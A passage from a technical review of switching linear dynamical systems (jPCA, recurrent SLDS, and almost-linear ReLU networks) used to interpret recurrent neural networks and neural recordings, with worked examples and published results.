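To validate the surrogate, Smith and colleagues compared it with jPCA, an established method for finding rotations in population activity. jPCA reduces the states to their main principal components and fits a linear relation between the state and its rate of change. It constrains the eigenvalues of this relation to be purely imaginary, so the fitted system can rotate but cannot grow or decay. Each pair of eigenvalues defines a plane and a frequency of rotation. Earlier work had found rotations in these recordings, both with jPCA alone and with ordinary LFADS.

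Smith and colleagues applied jPCA to the states of the co-trained GRU and compared the resulting planes with those of the JSLDS. Four of the top five JSLDS planes were similar to the first four jPCA planes. The frequencies of the matched planes also agreed closely, which the matching did not guarantee because it used only the planes' directions.

Their measure of similarity is lenient, though. The minimum angle between two planes is the angle between their closest pair of directions, so two planes that share a single line have a minimum angle of zero. Smith and colleagues counted 30 to 40 degrees as high overlap. That is striking compared with two random planes in a 100-dimensional space, which have a minimum angle of around 80 degrees. But in an eight-dimensional space, the smallest that can hold four separate planes, two random planes have a minimum angle of only about 50 degrees. The activity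 occupies far fewer than 100 dimensions, so the right comparison lies somewhere between these two values.

The jPCA check is also not very independent. The co-training loss had already forced the GRU's states close to the surrogate's, so jPCA was in effect fitting a linear system to trajectories that a linear system had nearly produced. Agreement confirms that the surrogate's eigenvalues describe the rotations in those trajectories. It cannot show that the dynamics are linear, because jPCA assumes they are, and it does not test the surrogate's decay rates, because jPCA allows no decay. Running jPCA on the ordinary LFADS generator or on smoothed spikes would have been a stronger test. The single fixed point of ordinary LFADS is better independent evidence, although it comes from the same recordings and nearly the same model.

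When a surrogate needs only one regime, there is no switching rule to interpret, and the reader can write down the whole trajectory from the initial state. An ordinary linear model fitted to the same data could have the same form, but the JSLDS could have used a different linear system for each reach, or for each phase of a movement, and it used only one. Co-training biases this result somewhat, because it rewards a GRU that its surrogate can follow. However, the ordinary generator also has a single fixed point, which makes it less likely that co-training alone produced the result.

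With a single linear system, everything that distinguishes one reach from another is in the initial state, which consists of 100 numbers. The encoder, a nonlinear recurrent network, infers them from the spikes of the whole trial. The surrogate explains how the activity unfolds from this state, but not how the encoder arrives at it or how the brain might set such a state before a movement begins.

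## Recurrent switching models fitted to recorded trajectories

Fixed-point linearization and the JSLDS both derive their linear systems from a network's equations. Nobody has such equations for a monkey's motor cortex, so Smith and colleagues had to train a GRU on recordings of its activity before they could linearize anything. A switching model can instead learn its linear systems from recorded trajectories alone, so it works the same way for a brain and an artificial network. The analyst supplies a sequence of measurements and chooses the number of regimes. An algorithm then estimates the matrices of each regime, the boundaries between regimes, and which regime was active at each step.

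### Regimes with soft linear boundaries

A basic SLDS, whose next regime depends only on the current one, can learn that a switch happens every 50 steps on average, but not that it happens whenever the state crosses a certain line. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, removed this limitation by letting the continuous state influence the switching. Linderman, Johnson and colleagues published a revised version in 2017. With $x_t$ for the model's continuous state, to keep it apart from a network's state $h_t$, the recurrent SLDS (rSLDS) is

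$$z_t \sim \pi(\nu_t), \qquad \nu_t = R^{(z_{t-1})} x_{t-1} + r^{(z_{t-1})},$$

$$x_t = A^{(z_t)} x_{t-1} + b^{(z_t)} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + d + \eta_t.$$

The second line is an ordinary SLDS plus a measurement equation, in which $y_t$ is the recorded activity and $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are Gaussian noise. The first line is new. It computes $K-1$ numbers $\nu$ from the state, and the function $\pi$ turns them into probabilities for the $K$ regimes through a series of yes-or-no choices:

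$$P(z = k) = \sigma(\nu_k)\prod_{j<k}\bigl(1-\sigma(\nu_j)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(\nu) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\nu}}.$$

Regime 1 has probability $\sigma(\nu_1)$, regime 2 gets a share $\sigma(\nu_2)$ of the remaining probability, and so on, with the last regime getting the rest. Statisticians call this stick-breaking. Each $\nu_k$ is linear in the state, so the states where $\sigma(\nu_k) = 1/2$ form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

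The nearest-point surrogate of the one-unit memory had boundaries at ±0.479. An rSLDS can approximate them with $\nu_1 = 50(x - 0.479)$ for the upper regime and $\nu_2 = 50(-0.479 - x)$ for the lower one, which leaves the remaining probability to the middle regime. A state 0.1 above the upper boundary then belongs to the upper regime with probability 0.993, and a state 0.01 above it with probability 0.62. Larger weights make the boundaries sharper.

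The order of the regimes matters in this scheme. The middle regime could not come first, because a single cut cannot separate it from the regimes on both sides. Linderman and colleagues call this dependence on order undesirable and search for a suitable order before the main fit.

Several simpler models are special cases of the rSLDS. If $R$ is zero, the model is a basic SLDS. If $R$ and $r$ are the same for every current regime, the next regime depends only on the state. Linderman and colleagues call this the recurrence-only model and consider it less flexible but very easy to interpret. Another special case omits the hidden state and applies the switching dynamics directly to the measurements.

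The switching rule can also depend on external inputs. For the one-unit memory, a rule based on $2x + u$ would select the middle regime when a pulse of −2 arrives, unlike the nearest-point rule.

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes the rSLDS as a piecewise-linear function of the latent variables, but notes that the latent state does not generally determine the regime, because switching is random. If the boundaries between regimes are sharp, switching depends only on the latent state, and there is no noise, the model becomes a deterministic piecewise-linear map, which is exactly the form of an almost-linear network.

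### How the fit alternates

Fitting has to recover the regimes, the continuous states and the parameters, and each of these is fairly easy to estimate when the other two are known. Linderman and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn from its probability distribution given the current values of the others, and repeats the cycle many times:

1. Given the regimes and the parameters, one forward pass through the data and one backward pass draw a whole trajectory of continuous states. The cost grows in proportion to the length of the recording.
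2. Given the states, a similar pair of passes draws the sequence of regimes.
3. Given both, a linear regression of $x_{t+1}$ on $x_t$ within each regime updates $A$, $b$ and the noise, and logistic regressions of the next regime on the state update $R$ and $r$.

The first step is harder in the rSLDS than in the basic SLDS. In the basic SLDS, the previous state, the next state and the measurement all give Gaussian evidence about $x_t$. Products of Gaussians are Gaussian, so the passes need only closed-form formulas. In the rSLDS, the next regime is also evidence about $x_t$. If the system switched to regime 1, $x_t$ was probably on regime 1's side of the boundary. This evidence enters as a logistic function of $x_t$, and a Gaussian times a logistic function is not Gaussian, so the closed-form formulas no longer apply.

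Linderman and colleagues solve this with a method that Polson, Scott and Windle published in 2013, which introduces one auxiliary random variable $\omega$ for each yes-or-no choice. For a choice $a$, equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, the identity is

$$\frac{(e^{\nu})^a}{1+e^{\nu}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\kappa\nu}\int_0^\infty e^{-\omega\nu^2/2}\,p(\omega)\,d\omega, \qquad \kappa = a - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

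where $p(\omega)$ is the density of a Pólya-gamma distribution. Once $\omega$ has a value, the expression on the right is the exponential of a quadratic function of $\nu$, and therefore Gaussian in the state. In effect, the choice becomes a noisy measurement of $\nu$, with value $\kappa/\omega$ and variance $1/\omega$.

At the boundary, where $\nu = 0$, $\omega$ averages 0.25, so a "yes" acts like a measurement of 2 with variance 4 and pulls the state towards the "yes" side. At $\nu = 10$, $\omega$ averages 0.05, so a "yes" acts like a measurement of 10 with variance 20. This measurement matches the current value and carries little weight, which is appropriate because a "yes" is expected that far onto the "yes" side.

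The sampler draws new values of $\omega$ in every cycle and discards them at the end. Averaged over $\omega$, the model is exactly the original rSLDS, so the method adds no approximation, unlike particle filters and Laplace approximations. The samples are guaranteed to come from the correct distribution only if the sampler runs long enough, and Linderman and colleagues claim only that theirs explores at least one peak of that distribution.

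The starting point therefore matters. They initialize the continuous states with principal component analysis or factor analysis, fit a simpler switching model to those states to get initial regimes, and then choose an order for the regimes. They also set a prior under which each regime's dynamics are typically stable, with a largest eigenvalue magnitude of nearly 1. This is a reasonable default, but it calls for care in work on memory because a fitted eigenvalue near 1 may come from the prior when a regime has few data points.

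### Tests on systems with known equations

The easiest test is to fit an rSLDS to data generated by an rSLDS. Linderman and colleagues simulated a system with four regimes that drives a two-dimensional state around an oval track, and observed it through ten noisy channels for 10,000 steps. After 1,000 cycles of sampling, the fit recovered the four regimes and a rotated version of the track. A basic SLDS could also assign the steps to the right regimes, but it failed to generate accurate new trajectories. Its regimes last for random times that don't depend on the state's position, so its trajectories left the straight sections at arbitrary places.

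The Lorenz system is a harder test because its equations are not piecewise linear. Its trajectory loops in one plane, then another, switching at irregular intervals. Linderman and colleagues fitted an rSLDS with two regimes to 100 binary channels generated from the system's three variables, withholding the data from 200 consecutive steps. The model assigned one rotating linear system to each plane and separated the two regimes with a flat boundary. It identified when the system changed planes even during the withheld steps.

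To compare the models as generators, they measured the longest time that a simulated trajectory kept the first channel in its high-probability state, which corresponds to one side of the attractor:

| Source of the trajectory | Longest stay (steps) |
|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 215 |
| rSLDS | 192 ± 84 |
| Basic SLDS | 91 ± 33 |

The true value lies well within the spread of the rSLDS and almost four standard deviations above the mean of the basic SLDS. But the rSLDS spread is wide, and the statistic covers only one feature of the attractor. With its usual parameter values, the Lorenz system has three fixed points, one at the center of each set of loops and a saddle between them. A model with two linear regimes has at most one fixed point per regime, so it can represent the saddle only through the position of the boundary, if at all. The two-regime surrogate of the one-unit memory lost its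 middle fixed point in the same way.

Likelihood, the usual score for such models, barely reflected the advantage of recurrence in another of their tests. Linderman and colleagues modeled the movements of five professional basketball players using 30 regimes and 256,103 time steps. On held-out data, the model with recurrence (state-dependent switching) scored 8.124 nats per step (a logarithmic measure of probability), the model without it 8.110, and a random walk 5.073. The gain from recurrence was 0.47% of the improvement over the random walk. They point out that likelihood, as a single aggregate measure, does not show whether a model captures a specific feature or is easier to interpret.

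### Refinements and the defects they repair

*Tree-Structured Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems for Multi-Scale Modeling* (Nassar, Bugallo and colleagues, 2018) addresses the dependence on order by arranging the choices as a tree. One boundary divides the state space in two, a further boundary divides each half, and the regimes are the leaves. With eight regimes, a leaf depends on three choices, whereas the last regime in a sequential scheme depends on seven. For a network that stores three bits, the tree could split on one bit at each level, as a person would when describing the cube.

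The internal nodes of the tree also have linear dynamics. The prior centers each child's matrices on its parent's, with a spread that shrinks at every level, so it favors similar dynamics in neighboring regimes. Nassar and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to writing each leaf's matrix as a sum of contributions along the path from the root. The root describes the whole space coarsely, and each level adds a correction. An analyst can stop at any depth and get a simpler model from the same fit. This handles the tradeoff between accuracy and readability better than fitting several separate models, although the analyst still has to choose the depth.

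Fox and colleagues addressed the number of regimes by placing a hierarchical Dirichlet process prior on them. Their work predates the rSLDS, and switching in their model does not depend on the continuous state. The prior allows infinitely many regimes but makes those already in use more likely to recur, so a finite recording uses a limited number. Because this prior permits unrealistically fast switching, they added a parameter that raises each regime's probability of continuing. The prior favors simpler explanations among models that fit equally well, but this does not establish that the selected number of regimes is a property of the system.

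When fitted to short recordings, the rSLDS can also cut one movement into many short regimes. Słupiński and Lipiński (2024), in *Bayesian Inference in Recurrent Explicit Duration Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, added a countdown to the model. On entering a regime, the model draws a duration that may depend on the state, and it cannot switch until the countdown ends. They tested it on recordings of dancing honeybees, whose movements alternate between a waggle and turns to either side. On three of the six recordings, the share of correctly labeled time steps rose from 0.37 to 0.85. On all six together, it rose only from 0.37 to 0.42 with the same sampler initialization, and from 0.40 to 0.62 with another.

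A countdown is hard to justify for an artificial network. The network's next state depends only on its current state and input, so a timer can influence it only if the state already contains that timer. The same argument favors the recurrence-only model when the network's full state is known, since the previous regime cannot add information. The countdown helps with animals because the recordings omit most of what determines their behavior.

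The abrupt change of dynamics at a boundary creates artifacts. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* reports that an rSLDS may oscillate between regimes when a trajectory runs close to a boundary. Suppose, for example, that a one-dimensional state moves down by 0.1 per step when it is positive and up by 0.1 when it is negative. Starting from 0.05, it alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 forever. The system that produced the data may not oscillate. The smooth update $x - 0.1\tanh(x/0.2)$ behaves almost identically away from zero, but it has a stable fixed point at zero with slope 0.5. Neither linear regime has a fixed point, so a list of the regimes' fixed points would omit the smooth system's only one.

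The Gaussian-process version treats the dynamics as an unknown smooth function. Its prior favors functions that are linear within each region and change gradually from one region to the next. The fit also gives an uncertainty for the dynamics, which helps a scientist judge whether a line attractor exists. However, the model is not linear near a boundary, so an analyst cannot determine its behavior there from one matrix.

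In the most recent refinement, *Inferring Multi-Timescale Neural Dynamics with Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, Gong, Zhang and Saxena (2026) note that matrices with different eigenvalues can make almost the same predictions, because the likelihood depends only indirectly on decay rates. They keep the basic SLDS, without recurrence, but change two parts of the fitting procedure. They initialize the matrices from correlations in the data across several time lags, which contain more information about slow decay than one-step changes do. They also use a separate estimate of the continuous state for each candidate regime. The standard algorithm has one shared estimate, so when the active regime is uncertain, it fits each matrix partly to data from other regimes.

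They simulated 128 channels driven by a ten-dimensional state that alternated between two regimes. One had time constants of 10, 40 and 100 milliseconds, the other 20, 80 and 300. For spike counts, their example gave

| Measure | Standard SLDS fit | Gong and colleagues' fit |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in held-out states | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy of the regime labels | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Error in the time constants | 44% | 11% |

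With two regimes, an accuracy of 0.54 is close to guessing, so the standard fit barely told the regimes apart even though it reconstructed the states as well as the improved fit. This difference between the methods depends on the type of measurement. With Gaussian noise in place of spike counts, both had a median error of about 6%. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not show that a fit has found the correct regimes.

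### Fitting the states of a trained network

Most published studies fit recurrent switching models to simulated systems, animal behavior or brain recordings. Few fit them to the hidden states of trained artificial networks, so the evidence that the method works comes from systems such as the racetrack and the Lorenz attractor.

Such a study would be simple to design. The analyst would run the network on its task, record $h_t$ and $u_t$ at every step, and fit the version of the model without a hidden state. Because the states are known exactly, the first step of the sampler is unnecessary. The analyst would only need to assign each time step to a regime, fit a regression in each regime, and learn boundaries that predict these assignments.

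The main obstacle to fitting these models is the high dimension of the hidden state. In a network with 100 units, each regime requires fitting 101 coefficients per unit, including the offset, so a regime with fewer than 101 independent time steps has no unique solution. Trajectories also tend to occupy few dimensions, so the data do not determine how the matrix acts in the remaining directions. For a language model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, one matrix has nearly 17 million entries. An analyst would have to project the states onto a few principal components first, and the fitted model could not then predict the effect of a disturbance outside those components.

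The one-unit memory is small enough to show what a fit does well and what it gets wrong. Starting from 0.1, the network passes through 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936, 0.954 and 0.957. Suppose that an analyst knows only these states, uses two regimes with a boundary at 0.5, and fits a line to the steps in each by least squares. The results are

$$x' = 0.050 + 1.575\,x \quad (x < 0.5), \qquad x' = 0.648 + 0.328\,x \quad (x \ge 0.5).$$

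When run forward from 0.1, this model stays within 0.01 of the network at each of the seven steps. The surrogate built from the network's fixed points had a rollout error of up to 0.164. The fitted lines are more accurate because each one minimizes its error across all the states the run visited, whereas a tangent is exact at one point and does not account for the others.

The local description is much worse. The fitted upper regime has its fixed point only slightly off, at 0.965 instead of 0.9575, but its slope is 0.328 instead of 0.166. An analyst would conclude that a small displacement from the memory shrinks to about a third of its size in one step, when it actually shrinks to about a sixth. The regression averages the steep part of the curve around 0.64 with the flat part near the memory, so the fitted slope is wrong for both.

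The fitted model is least accurate for states that the recorded trajectory did not visit, and the seven steps used for fitting do not reveal these errors. The unstable point of the fitted lower regime is at −0.086, but the true one is at zero. States between −0.086 and zero would rise to the upper memory in the model, but they go to the lower memory in the network. States below −0.086 would fall without limit in the model, because the recording contains no evidence of the lower memory and the model has no regime for it.

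With an artificial network, the analyst can widen the recording by starting the network from many different states, adding noise to its trajectories, or applying pulses that rarely occur in the task, and then fit the model to the result. Noise also helps near a stable point, where a network without noise comes to rest and every recorded step is the same. A wider recording gives a more complete description of the network, but some of the model's regimes may then describe states far from those of the task, where the network behaves in ways it never uses.

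### How much the data determine

A smooth nonlinear network has no true number of regimes. The error of the best linear fit to a piece of a smooth curve shrinks roughly with the square of the piece's width, so doubling the number of pieces along a direction cuts the error to about a quarter. More data will therefore usually support more regimes, and the number selected by held-out likelihood depends on the recording length and noise level as well as the network. A number such as eight for the three-bit memory is notable because it can be interpreted in terms of the task, not because a score selected it.

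Even with the number of regimes fixed, several models can describe the same data equally well. Relabeling the regimes does not change the fit. If two neighboring regimes have the same matrices and offsets, the boundary between them can be anywhere. If no trajectory passes through the space between two groups of states, many boundaries separate them equally well. In the ordinary three-bit GRU, this space includes the saddles that determine whether a weak pulse flips a bit.

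When the continuous state is hidden, its coordinates are also arbitrary. An invertible matrix $S$ turns the state into $Sx$, each $A$ into $SAS^{-1}$, and $C$ into $CS^{-1}$, and the predictions stay the same. As Gong and colleagues note, the eigenvalues survive this change, so time constants and rotation frequencies have a meaning independent of the coordinates. Transient growth does not survive it. The matrix

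$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

can more than double the length of a displacement in one step. If the second coordinate is measured in units one twentieth the size, the entry 2 becomes 0.1 and the growth disappears. An analyst who wants to study selection by non-normal dynamics, as in the context-dependent network, therefore needs the network's own coordinates or the measurement matrix $C$.

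Mathematicians call a model identifiable if two versions of it that assign the same probabilities to all observations must have the same internal structure, apart from such harmless changes. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, prove results of this kind for recurrent switching models, in which each regime may be nonlinear. Earlier theorems mostly covered switching that ignores the continuous state, or else assumed that the number of regimes was known. The first of the new results rests on seven assumptions:

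| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Measurements | An invertible function of the hidden state and independent Gaussian noise produces them |
| Dynamics | Each regime moves the state by its own analytic (very smooth) function plus Gaussian noise that is independent across coordinates |
| Switching | The probabilities vary continuously with the state, except on a negligible set such as a boundary |
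| Persistence | In some region, every regime is more likely to continue than to end |
| Separation | For some state in that region, each regime has a possible history that ends there and clearly points to that regime |
| Noise | Each regime has a coordinate in which its noise is at least as large as that of every other regime |
| Local variation | At some state, the dynamics of at least one regime have an invertible Jacobian |

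Under these conditions, the data determine the hidden state up to an affine transformation (an invertible matrix and a shift). The analyst must either know the number of regimes or assume that the switching probabilities are an analytic function of the state, as they are with logistic boundaries. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues then show that the regimes and the switching process are determined up to relabeling, and that differences in noise between regimes can reduce the affine transformation to a reordering and rescaling of the coordinates.

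How easily the separation assumption is met depends on where the regimes are compared. In a one-dimensional example with three regimes from Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, a single step that ends at a state of 1 makes the true regime at least $e^5$, or about 150, times as likely as any other. For a step that ends at 0.5, the ratio can be as low as $e^{0.67}$, or about 2. If the three regimes are equally likely beforehand, that ratio is slightly too low to decide between them from one step, so the analyst would need a longer history. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues concede that persistence and separation are harder to interpret than their other assumptions.

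The persistence assumption also rules out the recurrence-only model. If the next regime depends only on the state, then at any given state the probabilities of staying in each regime add up to 1, so they cannot all exceed one half. The theorem about hidden states therefore does not cover this version of the rSLDS, which is the easiest to draw and best matches a deterministic network. An analyst who records a network's states directly does not need that theorem, but still has to add noise to the network before the results about regimes could apply.

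A more basic limit applies to networks that are not themselves switching systems, such as tanh networks. Identifiability guarantees a unique solution if a switching system generated the data, but these networks have no regimes to recover. The fit divides their state space in a convenient way, and a different error measure or recording would produce a different division.

Even finding the best-fitting model is difficult. Słupiński and Lipiński fitted the rSLDS to the racetrack data in two ways that differed only in whether five preliminary cycles held the regimes and states fixed. With each run of the track cut into five pieces, average accuracy was 0.31 in one case and 0.54 in the other. With ten pieces, the rSLDS had a slightly higher log-likelihood than the model with a countdown (about 91,300 against 90,400, a gap within the spread between fits), but it labeled 48% of the steps correctly,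 compared with 65% for the countdown model. Agreement between several fits from different starting points is therefore worth reporting along with the likelihood of the best fit.

### Checking a fitted fixed point

Each fitted regime of an rSLDS has a fixed point at $(I - A)^{-1} b$, provided that $A$ has no eigenvalue equal to 1, but the underlying system may not have a fixed point there. Fixed-point linearization needs the network's equations, but it derives each regime from a state where the network hardly moves, so its regimes describe the network near those states.

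An analyst with a fitted model should first check whether each fixed point lies inside its own region. If it lies outside, the state switches to another regime before reaching it, and the point only indicates the direction of movement. If the network's equations are available, the analyst should then apply the network once to each point and measure how far the state moves. In the one-unit example, it moves by 0.006 from the fitted upper point and by 0.084 from the fitted lower point. The first movement is small enough to suggest a real fixed point nearby. The second is about as large as the point's distance from zero, so the location is wrong. The fitted points could also be used to start Sussillo and Barak's search, which would find the true fixed points and their Jacobians.

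The corresponding check in a brain is to perturb the activity and observe how it responds. Earlier work had fitted an rSLDS to neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice during fights, and one regime had an approximate line attractor, which might hold the intensity of an aggressive state. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, found similar dynamics in mice that were held still while they watched other mice fight. Holding the mice still allowed the researchers to image individual neurons and activate chosen ones with light. When they stimulated neurons that contributed to the line attractor, the activity accumulated over successive pulses and persisted afterwards. When they pushed the activity away from the line, it quickly returned. A fitted line attractor predicts both results, whereas a model could reproduce the original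 recordings without predicting either. The experiment supports the attractor along the stimulated directions, but it did not test the model's boundaries or its other regimes.

The same test is very easy to run in an artificial network. An analyst can add a displacement to $h_t$ along a fitted slow direction, continue running the network, and compare the decay with the fitted eigenvalue. Displacements in other directions test the faster eigenvalues, and larger displacements test the boundaries. In the one-unit network, a displacement of 0.01 from the upper memory would shrink to about 0.0017 in one step, while the fitted slope predicts 0.0033. A single perturbation would therefore reveal an error that did not show up in seven steps of accurate prediction.

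## Almost-linear networks, in which the switching description is exact

Every linear piece so far has been an approximation, either a tangent to a curved update or a regression line through recorded states. A recurrent network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) needs no approximation. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. The network is therefore already a switching linear system, and its equations contain both the regimes and the switching rule.

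### The on/off pattern fixes the map

Take the update

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + W\phi(h_{t-1}) + C u_t + b, \qquad \phi(x) = \max(0, x),$$

where $A$ is a diagonal matrix, $W$ and $C$ are weight matrices and $b$ is a constant. A vanilla network with ReLUs in place of tanh has this form if its state consists of the values before the ReLU. Call a unit on if its value is positive and off otherwise. Write $c$ for the resulting pattern of ones and zeros, and $D_c$ for the diagonal matrix with that pattern on its diagonal. Then $\phi(h) = D_c h$, and the update becomes

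$$h_t = J_c h_{t-1} + C u_t + b, \qquad J_c = A + W D_c.$$

All states with the same pattern form one region, and $J_c$ is the recurrent Jacobian at every state in it. The linear description has no remainder, so its one-step and rollout errors are zero. The boundaries between regions lie where a unit's value is zero. The map is continuous there because a unit with value zero contributes nothing.

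To find the fixed points without input, set $h = J_c h + b$ and solve:

$$h^* = (I - J_c)^{-1} b.$$

This gives one candidate per pattern if $J_c$ has no eigenvalue equal to 1. The candidate is a fixed point of the network only if its own on/off pattern is $c$. Otherwise it is a virtual fixed point, outside the region where the matrix applies. Checking every pattern finds all isolated fixed points, including saddles, without requiring a choice of starting points or thresholds. An analyst can also use the same linear pieces to compute the boundaries between basins of attraction.

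The clipped memory $x' = \mathrm{clip}(2x + u, -1, 1)$ is small enough to work through. Two ReLU units can compute it:

$$p_t = 2\phi(p_{t-1}) - 2\phi(q_{t-1}) + u_t - 1, \qquad q_t = 2\phi(p_{t-1}) - 2\phi(q_{t-1}) + u_t - 3,$$

with the clipped state given by $x = \phi(p) - \phi(q) - 1$. The table lists the candidates $(p, q)$ without input and with the input held at −2.

| Pattern of $p$, $q$ | Candidate, no input | Real? | Candidate, input −2 | Real? |
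|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | (−1, −3) | yes, $x=-1$ | (−3, −5) | yes, $x=-1$ |
| on, off | (1, −1) | yes, $x=0$ | (3, 1) | no |
| on, on | (3, 1) | yes, $x=1$ | (1, −1) | no |
| off, on | (1, −1) | no | (0.33, −1.67) | no |

Without input, the three real points are the two memories and the unstable point between them. The input moves two of the candidates out of their regions, so only the lower memory remains. For a constant input $u$, the candidate for the upper memory is $(3+u,\, 1+u)$. Both units are on there only if $u$ exceeds −1, so the upper memory disappears at exactly $u = -1$. The corresponding limit for the tanh unit is −0.533, so the calculation is exact for the clipped network but only a rough guide to the original.

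### Too many regions

A network with $M$ ReLU units has $2^M$ activation patterns, which is about a million for 20 units and $10^{30}$ for 100. There are even more candidate cycles, because every sequence of $k$ patterns gives a candidate cycle of $k$ steps. An exact switching description can therefore still be too large to understand.

Many of these patterns may never occur. In the clipped memory, $q$ equals $p - 2$ after the first step, so $q$ cannot be on while $p$ is off. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, derived a general bound on the number of patterns that can occur. If the weight matrix of an $N$-unit network has rank $R$, the state moves in an $R$-dimensional space, and each unit cuts that space with one flat boundary. With 100 units and rank 2, the boundaries are 100 lines, which cut a plane into at most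 5,051 pieces, so an analyst can find every fixed point by solving at most 5,051 systems of two equations each.

Another approach uses fewer units. In *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Brenner, Hess and colleagues (2022) gave each unit a sum of several ReLUs, so that a network with a smaller state space could model the same system. Such a network usually still has a very large number of linear regions.

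Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, instead kept the units and made most of them linear. In their almost-linear RNN (AL-RNN), only the last $P$ of the $M$ units have a ReLU:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + W\phi^*(h_{t-1}) + b, \qquad \phi^*(h) = (h_1, \dots, h_{M-P},\, \phi(h_{M-P+1}), \dots, \phi(h_M)).$$

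A network with $P$ nonlinear units has at most $2^P$ regions, whatever its total number of units $M$. A network with 20 units, two of them nonlinear, has at most four. The linear units give the state enough dimensions to represent variables missing from the data and to keep different trajectories apart, but they add no regions. An analyst can therefore draw the whole partition from the values of the $P$ nonlinear units alone.

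The regimes of an AL-RNN are much less independent than those of an rSLDS. Switching one unit on or off changes a single column of $J_c$, so neighboring regions share all their other columns. This limits what one nonlinear unit can do. Suppose that unit $j$ is the only ReLU. By Cramer's rule, its value at each of the two candidate fixed points is

$$h^*_j = \frac{n}{\det(I - J_c)},$$

where $n$ is the determinant of $I - J_c$ after $b$ replaces column $j$. The two matrices differ only in column $j$, so $n$ is the same for both. If both points were stable, both determinants would be positive, and $h^*_j$ would have the same sign at each point. Both candidates would then lie on the same side of the boundary, and one of them would be virtual. A single nonlinear unit therefore cannot store a bit in two stable fixed points, however many linear units accompany it. The clipped memory needs its two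 ReLUs.

### A trajectory as a string of symbols

A trajectory can be written as a string of letters, with U for the region of the clipped memory's upper state, M for the middle region and L for the lower one. A pulse of −2.1 at the upper memory produces the string U M M M M L L L…, and a pulse of −2.01 produces U M M M M M M M L L L…. A pulse of −1.9 does not flip the bit and produces U M M M M U U U…. The closer the pulse is to the threshold, the more Ms the string contains.

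Brenner and colleagues also draw the code as a graph, with one node per region and an arrow from one node to another if a single step can lead there. They prove that a trajectory converges to a fixed point exactly when its string ends in one symbol repeated forever, converges to a cycle exactly when the string ends in a repeating block, and is irregular exactly when the string never becomes periodic.

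If the string ends in repetitions of one symbol, the state eventually stays in one region and follows a single linear system. The theorems assume that trajectories remain bounded and that no region's Jacobian has an eigenvalue of magnitude 1. A component along a growing direction would make the trajectory unbounded, so the state has only shrinking components and must converge to a fixed point. For a cycle, the same argument applies to the product of the matrices along the repeating block, provided that this product also has no eigenvalue of magnitude 1.

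Brenner and colleagues consider the excluded case practically impossible in trained networks, since an eigenvalue would need a magnitude of exactly 1. But networks that store graded quantities have eigenvalues with magnitudes very close to 1. In one dimension, with $b = 0.01$, an eigenvalue of 0.999 puts the fixed point at 10 and an eigenvalue of 0.998 puts it at 5. A tiny change in the weights can move the fixed point across the state space while hardly affecting the next hundred steps. For such a network, the eigenvalue and its direction are more informative than the fixed point's exact location.

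### Reconstructing chaotic systems

Brenner and colleagues designed the AL-RNN for dynamical systems reconstruction, in which a model learns from recorded time series to generate the same long-run behavior as the system that produced them. They tested it on the Lorenz system and on the Rössler system, whose trajectory spirals outward in a plane, rises out of it and falls back near the center.

Both systems are chaotic, so small differences between two trajectories grow exponentially. Even an excellent model soon diverges from the recording, which makes rollout error a poor score. Brenner and colleagues used two other scores, both computed from long runs of the model by itself. One is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of states the model visits differs from the true one. The other is the average Hellinger distance between power spectra, which compares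 how strongly each frequency appears in the true and generated signals. Both equal zero for a perfect match. Both depend only on the states on the attractor, so they do not measure how the system returns after a large disturbance.

In both systems, 20 units were enough, and very few had to be nonlinear:

| System | Nonlinear units | Regions in use | What the regions contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rössler | 1 | 2 | an outward spiral; a half-turn that returns the state to the spiral |
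| Lorenz | 2 | 3 of 4 | two outward spirals; a saddle between them |

The two-regime rSLDS lacked the third Lorenz region. Each of the true system's three fixed points has a counterpart in the network, and the graph shows that the region around the saddle distributes trajectories between the two lobes. Both reconstructions closely match minimal piecewise-linear versions that Amaral, Letellier and Aguirre built by hand in 2006.

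The graphs were also identical across 20 training runs, and the fixed points and largest eigenvalues hardly varied. In contrast, when every unit had a ReLU, the assignment of regions to parts of the attractor changed strongly between runs. The consistency of the almost-linear networks supports treating the regions as a property of the system, although every run used the same kind of network, whose regimes have to meet continuously at flat boundaries.

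The small networks reproduce the overall shape of each attractor but not its exact geometry or timing. Adding nonlinear units improves both. A Rössler network with 30 units, ten of them nonlinear, matched the attractor almost perfectly. Four regions covered the plane, and most of the additional regions covered the part of the trajectory that rises out of it, where the system's only nonlinear term has the most effect. In another Rössler network with ten nonlinear units, the state visited 45 of the 1,024 possible regions and spent 80% of its time in four of them. An analyst can merge surplus regions after training, as Tamura and Tanaka do.

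Brenner and colleagues set the number of nonlinear units, $P$, to the value beyond which the scores stop improving, and penalizing nonlinear units gave the same number. They leave open how to show that a reconstruction from real data is minimal. Reconstructions of the Lorenz and Rössler systems can be checked against known hand-made versions, but other systems lack this check.

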